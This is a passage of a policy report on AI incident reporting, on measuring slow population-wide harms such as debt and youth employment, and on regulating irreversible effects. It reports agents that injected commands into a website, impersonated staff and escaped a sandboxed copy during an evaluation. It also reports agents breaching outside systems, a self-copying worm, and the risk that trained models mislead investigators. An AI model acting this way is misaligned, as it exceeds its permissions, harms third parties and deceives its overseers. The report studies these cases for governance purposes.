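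Leading AI companies already have an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the agreement as narrow and says that details of its use are unclear.

These recommendations suit break-ins better than gradual harms, because reports, investigations and repairs all begin with an event that somebody has noticed. Preserving data is the exception, because it would let investigators reconstruct a slow change that no one recognised at the time.

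### Open models and agents

GovAI's brief and the state laws focus on companies that build the most advanced models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus leaves out much of the risk. The RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. The self-copying worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on an open-weight model. Matias and Zhang would instead base coverage on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

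The developer of an open-weight model can't observe what happens on other people's machines. One proposal would therefore extend reporting duties along the supply chain to those who adapt a model, build agents on it or deploy it. This would capture more incidents, but it would also cover small firms that have never written an incident report. The proposal therefore includes infrastructure to reduce the burden of reporting, common standards for reports and post-incident analysis, and strong conflict-of-interest rules.

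They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say there is no reliable method yet for limiting this problem. An investigator who relies on a model's own account of its actions may therefore get the cause wrong, so records from outside the model, such as server logs, are safer evidence.

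### What voluntary reports achieve

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into the site's database and impersonated named members of Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but twice they worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one.

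Nobody was harmed and no law required a report, but within weeks of the near miss both organisations published one on the same day. Trajectory's report described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks that each organisation was candid partly because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Other cases support his explanation. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside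 laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

This pressure is mostly missing for gradual harms. A website's owner can find an attack in the server logs and threaten to publish it, but drivers who each pay two cents too much for a litre of petrol have no such evidence, so neither station's software provider has to fear disclosure.

### Volume, cost, exposure and secrecy

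Reporting near misses could overwhelm the authorities. Suppose a company's agents complete 50 million tasks a year, and an agent tries something its permissions block in one of every 10,000. That company alone would report 5,000 near misses a year, and the AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and rules that let regulators drop a type of event once they understand it. But gradual harm consists largely of events that look routine, so dropping them could hide it. A company could instead send a monthly count of each type of event and describe only the new or serious ones, which would take little work and still show a rising trend.

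Paperwork may be the obstacle for smaller companies. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, says the Commission's proposed template for Article 73 is extensive and the deadlines are short, and notes that companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

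Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The facts in the report could still help someone who sues the company. A company that must report only the problems it has found can also avoid reporting by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena would therefore combine reporting duties with minimum requirements for risk assessment.

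A safe harbour would address the same fear more directly. In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one to protect developers from liability arising from their participation in reporting. It would need the same limits as the legal protection Frimpong wants for honest disclosure, so that victims such as Hugging Face could still bring claims. But if it covered only regulators' fines, lawyers might still advise companies not to report. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems sensible, since nobody has shown how much protection it takes to change what AI companies report.

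Secrecy is the hardest of these problems for harms with many causes. Reports can contain trade secrets, personal data and unfixed security flaws, so companies want assurances that authorities will keep them confidential. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit anonymous, combined reports. But there are so few frontier developers that a reader could often guess which one was involved, and combining reports removes the details needed to connect incidents at different companies. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict what an agency may share about companies' internal use of models. If Illinois and New York each hold half the evidence of a pattern and can't share it, neither will see the whole pattern. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries, but only after both sides have signed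 an agreement on how to protect it.

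## How can effects spread across a whole society be measured?

Suppose an AI system that gives financial advice raises the share of its users who fall into serious debt each year from 1.00% to 1.05%. (These figures are an illustration.) If 100 million people use the system, it causes 50,000 extra cases a year. A researcher could look for the difference by comparing users with similar people who don't use the system. Each group would need about

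n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance). With rates of 0.0100 and 0.0105, n is about 640,000.

Groups of that size would contain about 6,400 and 6,720 cases, a gap of 320. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 114 about one time in three. Detecting a rise to 1.10% would require only about 163,000 people in each group, because the formula squares the difference between the rates.

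National credit records would provide a large enough sample. If they covered all 100 million users, cases would rise from 1,000,000 to 1,050,000, while chance typically moves such a total by only about 1,000. But the total doesn't show why cases rose. Interest rates may have gone up in the same year, or lenders may have relaxed their rules.

Effects get harder to attribute to the system as more people use it. If 95% of adults use it, the remaining 5% are probably unusual in age, income or attitude to technology, and any of these could change their risk of debt by more than 0.05 points. The system may also affect people who never use it, for example if they share a household budget with someone who does. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the harm.

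### NIST's review of monitoring

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, investigated what makes deployed AI systems hard to monitor. It held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from both by theme. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report the results, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. (They put total attendance at over 250, but their figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) They divide monitoring into six categories:

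| Category | What it asks | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Noticing a gradual decline in performance |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Collecting logs from many separate machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and AI systems change each other |
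| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No agreed measures of benefit |

Rao and colleagues also report that incident logs work poorly for diffuse, large-scale effects. Open-weight models are another obstacle, and one workshop participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

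Large-scale impacts are one of the six categories, but Rao and colleagues exclude societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models to keep the work manageable. They cover only measurements of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, so national debt figures would fall outside the review even if AI advice were pushing them up. Because the review is a collection of experts' views, it shows what they find difficult but not how often monitoring misses something.

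### A proposal to link use with harm

Connecting a change in society to an AI system requires combining information that different organisations hold. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information. Companies that host models know which industries use them and how much. Companies that build applications know what people use them for. Information about incidents and wider impacts comes from incident reports, surveys and statistics such as employment rates.

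For software that screens job applications, a host's figures might show that most large employers in one industry rely on the same model. Data on its use would show that they use it to reject candidates, and employment statistics might show that some groups were getting fewer jobs there. Each fact alone is unremarkable, but together they would give an authority good reason to test the model for discrimination. Stein and colleagues also want each finding to lead to a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard.

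They argue that governments should lead in measuring these effects, because outside researchers mostly have to rely on public data and companies have little incentive to share more. Governments could start by asking companies to share data voluntarily, and legislate where that fails. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, already lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys.

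An earlier paper, Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), proposed that governments continuously test deployed systems for harm. It cited Gender Shades, a one-off 2018 audit that found commercial facial recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Under their proposal, governments would use only information available to an ordinary customer. This is enough to find bias in a product but not to measure how many people the product affects, so Stein and colleagues ask companies for usage data.

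Stein and colleagues support their case with examples from other industries:

- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) links the effects of drugs on the population to the observations of individual doctors, and can respond with a warning label or remove a drug from sale.
- Transport safety boards investigate accidents, which has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.
- Hospitals' incident reports work best when they lead to standard corrective actions.
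- Payment companies send aggregated data to the UK's statistics office, which suggests that regular data from AI companies is feasible too.

Stein and colleagues claim only that monitoring in other industries has been at least partly effective. They acknowledge that monitoring can be poor when an industry pays for it, and that data on which industries use AI may reveal business opportunities to competitors. To the second concern, they reply that limited publication could encourage useful competition, and that when governments promised companies full confidentiality in the past, commercial interests sometimes conflicted with public safety.

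The weakest part of the proposal is inferring causes from linked data. Stein and colleagues suggest comparing economic outcomes with AI use across regions. But people in richer countries use AI more, and the same is probably true of richer regions, so a simple comparison could make prosperity that existed before AI look like an effect of it.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because trials before approval usually include too few people to reveal rare side effects. After approval, monitoring works roughly like this:

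1. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects.
2. Analysts look for reactions that are unusually common in reports about one drug, much as Dai and colleagues' test does for complaints about an AI system. If 5% of a drug's reports mention liver damage, compared with 1% for all other drugs, they investigate.
3. Researchers use insurance claims and medical records to compare people who took the drug with similar people who took a different drug for the same illness.
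4. The regulator adds a warning, restricts the drug or withdraws it.

The reports raise a suspicion, and the medical records help researchers test it. Most AI systems have no equivalent to those records. A pharmacy records who received which drug, at what dose and when, but no public record shows who used which chatbot. A drug's composition also stays the same for years, while a developer may change a model every few weeks. And researchers can compare patients who take one drug with patients who take another, but people who use no AI are becoming rare and probably differ from users in other ways.

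Outcomes are also harder to record for AI than for drugs. Doctors have a standard code for liver damage, but there is none for worse judgement or less varied writing. One person's use of AI can affect other people, such as rival applicants for a job. This is less common with drugs, although vaccines and antibiotics are exceptions.

The comparison with drugs works much better for AI used inside an institution that keeps good records. A hospital can record which scans its software examined, which version it used and what later happened to each patient. Researchers could then follow nearly the same steps as for a drug.

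### Data on how people use AI

Several developers now publish studies of how people use their systems. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, groups conversations by topic and gives analysts summaries so they don't have to read individual conversations. Merlin Stein, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, compared some of these studies in research for the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives a selection from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026).

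| System and period | Computing and mathematics | Education | Office and administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, January to September 2024 | 6.5% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | 36.6% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude's website and app, November 2025 | 36.0% | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude through other companies' software, November 2025 | 51.7% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Perplexity's browser agent, July to October 2025 | 30.4% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

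A government with only Microsoft's figures for Bing Copilot would think that few people use AI for programming. These figures differ from those for other AI systems partly because Microsoft's study assigns general activities to several occupations at once, which evens out the shares. But the systems also have different users, so no single developer's study can represent a whole society.

These studies also have no data on what happens after the conversation ends. Clio could show that many people ask about debt, but not whether they later paid it off. To find that out, Anthropic would need to link individual users to later records, and the summaries that protect users' privacy don't allow this.

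Stein's own study classifies 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents do things such as search a database, edit a file or send money, so it doesn't depend on developers' records of conversations. Between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of these tools support tasks with moderate stakes, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

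Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages that contain these tools. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, but not that an agent used it. The figures also leave out tools that run remotely or come built into a chatbot. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The tool data may be most useful as an early warning. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered the same feature and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein's team has tried out this kind of monitoring with the UK's financial authorities. A regulator could use the data to see that agents were gaining the ability to move money, but would need other data to find out whether anyone had lost money.

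Official surveys come closer to measuring outcomes because governments can sometimes link them to other records. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to government records of earnings and hours worked. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports that they found little effect two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Young workers and AI

The main official sources on American employment are either not detailed enough or not precise enough to follow young workers in particular occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, therefore used records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms, which employed 3.5 to 5 million people each month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

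From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap came from reduced hiring of young people, since they were leaving their jobs at a lower rate than before.

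Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Schindler point to remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and can slow their learning.

One way to test these explanations is to adjust for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this in a related analysis of firms they could track back to 2018, comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

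| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains little of it. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The effect of adjusting for education may mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

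Lambert and Schindler reach a different result using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they look at AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. Joshua Mask of Temple University also found no consistent negative effect in AI-exposed occupations, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

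The two main studies don't directly contradict each other, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure the mix of junior and senior new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, and they don't rule out large effects of AI on employment.

The effects of AI are hard to separate from those of remote work because both affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the underlying scores are correlated as strongly, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 1.6 times as large as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Having millions of payroll records doesn't help much, because the exposure scores differ only between occupations, and the analysis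 of the youngest workers includes only 608 occupations.

Timing gives some evidence for each side. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found differences before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had roughly returned to their earlier relative position, and the gap that then opened grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A one-time shift to remote work doesn't explain this continued growth as easily, although its effects could have built up slowly.

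The best evidence for AI's involvement is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mainly use it to support their own work. Remote work doesn't obviously explain this difference. But this classification of occupations relies on one company's users, who may not represent how employers use AI.

Population data can therefore count against some claims, such as that job losses were widespread by June 2026 or that interest rates explain the gap. Even these conclusions need some care, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and shows a bigger gap than national surveys do. The data can't yet show how much of the gap is due to AI, remote work or education. This matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve the problems of remote work, but more drastic measures would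 be necessary if AI were the main cause.

The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on which workplaces have adopted AI. Such data would help, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with non-adopters may not isolate its effects. A firm may both buy AI software and hire more people because it is growing, while another may stop hiring juniors a year before its software arrives. A firm that never adopts AI can also lose business to one that does.

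### Designs that could separate causes

A staggered release avoids the problem that people who choose to use a system may differ from those who don't. The developer releases the system in different places at different times, in random order, and compares the places that have it with those still waiting. If the places are whole towns, the comparison also includes effects on people who don't use the system, such as others in a user's household.

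Comparing towns that get an AI system early with towns that get it later requires many towns, because towns already differ from one another. Suppose each town has 10,000 adults, and the normal rate of serious debt varies between towns with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. To detect a rise from 1.00% to 1.05%, researchers would need about 315 towns in each group, or 3.15 million adults per group, even if everyone in the early towns used the system. They could use fewer towns if they also compared each town with its own past. But the comparison ends when the last town gets access, so with a six-month delay researchers would miss an effect that takes two years to appear. A longer delay would keep a useful product from people who want it.

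Researchers can form a comparison group without controlling the release, by matching users with non-users of the same age, income and previous debt. This is cheap and works even for systems that are already in use. But researchers can match people only on things they have measured. If people turn to a financial chatbot because they are already worried about money, they may have more debt later whatever advice they get.

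A developer can avoid this by withholding the system from people chosen at random. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT‑4o did something similar, but it ended before any slow effect could appear. Competing products also make the harm harder to detect. If 70% of the people without access use a rival that does the same harm, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.05 to 0.015 points, and each group needs about 7.2 million people instead of 640,000.

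Long-term cohort studies are the best way to measure slow effects. Researchers recruit people, ideally before they start using a system, and measure their AI use and their circumstances every year. This shows whether debt came before or after AI use. Cohorts are expensive, though, and people drop out, perhaps most often those in trouble. Cohorts are also poor at detecting small changes in rare events. The smallest rise that a cohort of 25,000 users and 25,000 non-users could reliably detect is from 1.00% to about 1.27%, more than five times the rise in the example.

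Cohorts work much better for things that researchers can measure in everyone, such as financial knowledge or unaided skill at work. With about 6,300 people in each group, researchers could detect a difference of one twentieth of a standard deviation in test scores, which is far too small for any individual to notice. But researchers don't control who in a cohort uses AI, so the results still depend on how similar users and non-users were at the start. It might be best to recruit a cohort first and then release the system to its members in random order.

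### The privacy objection

To measure harm to individuals, researchers need to know who used a system and what later happened to them. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages. If a government linked those conversations to credit and medical records, the database would be even more sensitive than a list of agent identifiers. Removing names might not be enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user. They also report that software for removing personal details misses much of the sensitive material in chats.

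One reply is that most measurements don't need the conversations. To test whether users of the financial system fall into debt more often, researchers need only four totals: users and non-users, with and without serious debt. An independent body could match usage records to debt records, publish the totals and delete the matches. But people would have to trust that body, because it would briefly hold both sets of records. The FDA's Sentinel system reduces this risk in drug monitoring by leaving the records with insurers and hospitals, which run the agency's analyses and mostly send back summary results. This is harder when the developer knows who used the system and a credit agency knows who is in debt, but cryptographic methods can let two organisations count the people on both their lists without sharing the lists.

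Researchers can also ask people for consent to study their chats, and some have already built collections this way. Stein and colleagues warn that people who know they are sharing their chats are not a representative sample. Someone with a gambling problem, for example, may well refuse, or may talk to the chatbot differently.

Stein and colleagues also point out that most of the data they want governments to request is aggregate statistics, such as the volume of use in each industry. These statistics are much less sensitive, but they can't show whether the people who used a system are the ones who were harmed.

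Four totals could show that the system's users fall into debt more often. But to find out which advice was responsible, and so what the developer should fix, somebody would probably have to examine conversations with users who later got into debt. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers, who describe this as a trade-off between privacy and detail.

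## What should governance do when effects cannot be undone?

Studies of a whole population can take years, and some effects may be permanent by the time the results arrive. A government can respond to this risk in three broad ways. It can block or delay a system's release to prevent such effects. It can allow the release only if someone can still withdraw the system later. Or it can help people adapt to the system, expecting it to spread.

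*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) argues for slow adoption when users may be unable to give a technology up. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, and *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the ability to withdraw a technology strengthens the case for using it early. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defends adaptation, but only as a complement to controls on AI systems.

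### What waiting is worth

An example with made-up numbers shows when each response makes sense. Releasing a system brings a benefit of 10 now. Later, there is an 80% chance of gaining another 10 and a 20% chance of losing 60.

| Choice | Now | Later, if the system is safe (80%) | Later, if it is harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with no way to withdraw | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
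| Release, and withdraw if harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait, and learn which case is true | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody can withdraw the system, releasing it now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6. Waiting is worth 8 if it reveals whether the system is safe, because the government then releases the system only if it is. If waiting reveals nothing, a later release has an expected value of −4, so the government would never release the system, and releasing it now would be better.

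Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open while learning more *quasi-option value*. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate article the same year. In the standard example, a government that is considering clearing a forest for farming can wait and still clear it next year, but once the forest is cleared, the government can't restore it if its species turn out to be valuable. The gain from waiting exists even if the government isn't averse to risk, because it comes from expected values alone.

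Definitions of quasi-option value differ. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the advantage of waiting over the best choice available without new information, which is 2 in the example (8 − 6). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) instead compares waiting with information to waiting without it, which gives 8. If nobody learns anything during the delay, Fisher's version is zero, while the OECD's comparison gives −6 because waiting gives up an immediate release worth 6.

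The dispute about releasing AI systems is therefore largely about how much people can learn without deploying them. If waiting has a probability q of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, it is worth 8q, so it is better than an irreversible release only if q is above 75%.

Quasi-option value may also matter less than ordinary estimates of costs and benefits. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation, but valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world mattered considerably more. For an AI system, a regulator might likewise gain more from a better estimate of the loss of 60 than from a precise calculation of the value of delay.

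### How much can people learn without deployment?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn over time whether a new technology is harmful. In their model, the technology may turn out to be harmful in many sectors, and some of those that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

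Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, they would put the chance that it is harmful at about 8.4%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can call for slower adoption, because its potential damage also grows faster. They acknowledge that they assumed, mostly for simplicity, that learning does not depend on how much the technology is used.

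Gans assumes the opposite, that harms can be discovered only through use. Suppose using a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and harm, if it occurs, causes a loss of 4 in each period of use. A planner who ignored learning would release the system only if the probability of harm was below 25%. But if the planner can withdraw it after one period and values the second period at 90% of the first, early use is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39%. (This figure follows from Gans's derivation. The formula printed in his January 2024 draft has a minus sign where the derivation gives a plus.) Even when nobody can reverse adoption, a planner who would otherwise reject the technology can find some early use worthwhile.

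In the first example, a pilot can settle whether to release the system. Suppose the developer releases it to 10% of its eventual users, and those users can't give it up afterwards. If the pilot always reveals whether the system is safe, it is worth 7.8, almost as much as waiting with full information. The pilot adds 1 immediately, a full release in the safe case adds 8 on average, and the pilot users' losses subtract 1.2 on average.

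The result changes under Gans's assumption that the chance of noticing harm is proportional to the number of users. The pilot then has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful system. If it finds nothing, the probability of harm falls from 20% to 18.4%, which is still too high for a full release, since that makes sense only below about 14.3%. The pilot is worth 0.6, and the best choice is to release the system to about 92% of users at once.

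The right assumption depends on the effect. Gans's assumption is reasonable for rare harms, which a small trial will probably miss. A much smaller trial would detect a loss of skill that affects most users, provided the trial lasts long enough and has a comparison group. Testers can learn much more in a closed environment about what an agent leaves behind than about whether scientists will copy a false reference.

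A country can also wait and learn from other countries' experience with a system. But this works only if another country goes first, and people there may use the system differently.

### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it down. The company learns from both greater use and the passage of time, and a side effect may become visible only after both.

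One recommendation is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it made the decision itself, and sets that as the company's maximum. The company can stay below this limit without a penalty, and the regulator revises later limits as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might cap a system at one million users in May and raise the cap to five million in August if the evidence is favorable.

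This policy gives society the best guaranteed result even when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The proof assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society is. If such a company goes slower than the limit, it must have a good reason, and society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the number of possible scales is finite, this is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

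These limits would be very hard to apply in practice. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set them, who should do so, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. A company that hosts an AI model can count its users, but once it has published the parameters, no later limit can control how far the model spreads. Koh and Sanguanmoo also treat a technology as simply good or bad, while most AI systems are good for some people and bad for others.

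Koh and Sanguanmoo don't call for immediate limits. They wrote in June 2026 that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training now seemed premature. The Hugging Face breach came a month later, though its financial damage was limited.

### How good must withdrawal be?

Withdrawal rarely removes a whole loss. In the first example, let w be the share of the later loss that withdrawal would prevent. Releasing the system is then worth

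18 − 12(1 − w)

If the possible loss is 60, releasing early is worth more than waiting with full information, which is worth 8, once w, the share of the loss that withdrawal prevents, is above one sixth. A fairly poor withdrawal procedure can therefore justify an early release. But a developer can rely less on fixing problems later as the possible loss grows. Withdrawal has to prevent about 92% of a loss of 600, and about 99% of a loss of 6,000.

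The system's owner also has to preserve the ability to withdraw it. A hospital needs staff who can still work without the software, and a city needs its old procedures. An agent's operator needs a list of what the agent has left running. All of this costs money for as long as the system is in use, even if nobody ever withdraws it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats pilots as a way to learn about a system without fully committing to it. It also cites earlier research warning that a staged decision preserves a real option only if the firm has a credible right to make the next choice, its possible loss is limited, and it still has a meaningful decision to make. Many AI pilots could fail these conditions. For example, a company that dismisses its translators at the start of a trial has little left to decide at the end.

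### Rules for organisms and chemicals

Regulators already apply stricter rules to some things that persist or spread. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs the release of genetically modified organisms. Its preamble warns that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. It therefore calls for releasing them in steps, reducing containment and increasing the scale only if the earlier steps appear safe.

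A company that wants to sell a GMO needs consent, which lasts at most ten years before renewal. It must submit a plan for monitoring both the effects its risk assessment predicted and unforeseen effects, and it must report the results when it applies for renewal. According to EU Monitor's copy of the Directive, member states must ensure traceability at all stages of marketing. If new evidence suggests that an approved GMO is dangerous, a member state can provisionally restrict or ban it. After a trial release ends, the organisation responsible must still send reports at intervals set in its consent. The AI Act has no comparable duty after a high-risk system's lifetime ends.

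Some people consider parts of this regime too strict. Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society, describes a proposal to give modified micro-organisms consent with no time limit. Authorities could still act on new evidence, but companies would no longer have to go through a renewal procedure in which that evidence is taken into account.

Under Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent organic pollutants, a chemical counts as persistent if its half-life (the time it takes for half of it to disappear) exceeds two months in water or six months in soil or sediment, though other evidence can suffice. The chemical must also be able to travel long distances. Evidence of this can be movement through the air together with a half-life in air of more than two days, or worrying levels measured far from any source. It must also build up in living things, and there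 must be evidence of harm. A committee then assesses its risks and the possible controls before the treaty's members decide whether to ban or restrict it.

The two regimes have features that would suit AI to different degrees.

| Feature | Use for AI |
|---|---|
| Permission that expires | Works for hosted systems and for systems inside institutions; has no effect on people who keep a downloaded copy unlawfully |
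| Monitoring for unpredicted effects | Works if somebody has access to outcomes and a comparison group |
| Reports after a release has ended | Works where an identifiable organisation ran the system |
| Traceability | Works along a commercial supply chain; often fails for copied text and anonymous uploads |
| Evidence of spread to distant places | Works for effects that leave a recognisable trace, such as a non-existent title in a later paper |
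| A fixed limit on half-life | Has no general equivalent |

An AI effect has no standard half-life because its persistence depends heavily on what people do with it. A false reference, for example, can disappear with a deleted draft or remain in a journal for decades. In the stock model from the beginning of this report, effects that fade by 10% a month and never reproduce have a half-life of about 6.6 months. If 5% also reproduce each month, the half-life is about 13.5 months. If 12% reproduce, the stock grows and has no half-life.

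A chemical's half-life varies with conditions such as temperature, but scientists can measure it in standard tests before large-scale use. For AI, a regulator could use narrower tests of how well an operator can clean up. In one such drill, independent testers could place 100 leftovers of the kind an AI agent might leave behind in the operator's systems, then count how many the operator finds and removes within a week. This would measure how well the operator can repair one kind of effect, but would provide little information about changes in users' skills or beliefs.

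### A proposed threshold for irreversible harm

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposes a general threshold, the "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline". It is a single author's proposal, and no regulator uses it. A harm crosses the threshold if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody can restore the affected system to something that works as well as before.
- The harm changes trust, credibility or an institution's standing across many decisions.
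- It spreads faster than a central authority can correct it.

Duseja would apply ordinary remedies to repairable harms. Companies would be strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness, for irreversible harms that stay local. Systems that could cause widespread irreversible harm would need built-in precautions, including traceable human oversight, limits on uncertain decisions, deliberate friction in the interface and records of where content came from. Economic policy would address job losses from AI that works as intended.

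The proposal sensibly separates severity from reversibility, since a serious harm may be repairable and a small one permanent. Duseja counts a harm as irreversible if the earlier state can't feasibly be restored within a period relevant to governance. That threshold would be hard to apply, as the false references show. Publishers could in principle correct every affected paper, but they had acted on fewer than 2% of those in Topaz's audit. Whether the harm counts as irreversible therefore depends on the deadline and on how much publishers are willing to spend.

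Duseja provides a scoring guide to make such judgements consistent, but some of the measurements they require don't exist. The rate at which false references reproduce is still unknown several years after they began to spread. A regulator would need that kind of information before release, while prevention is still possible.

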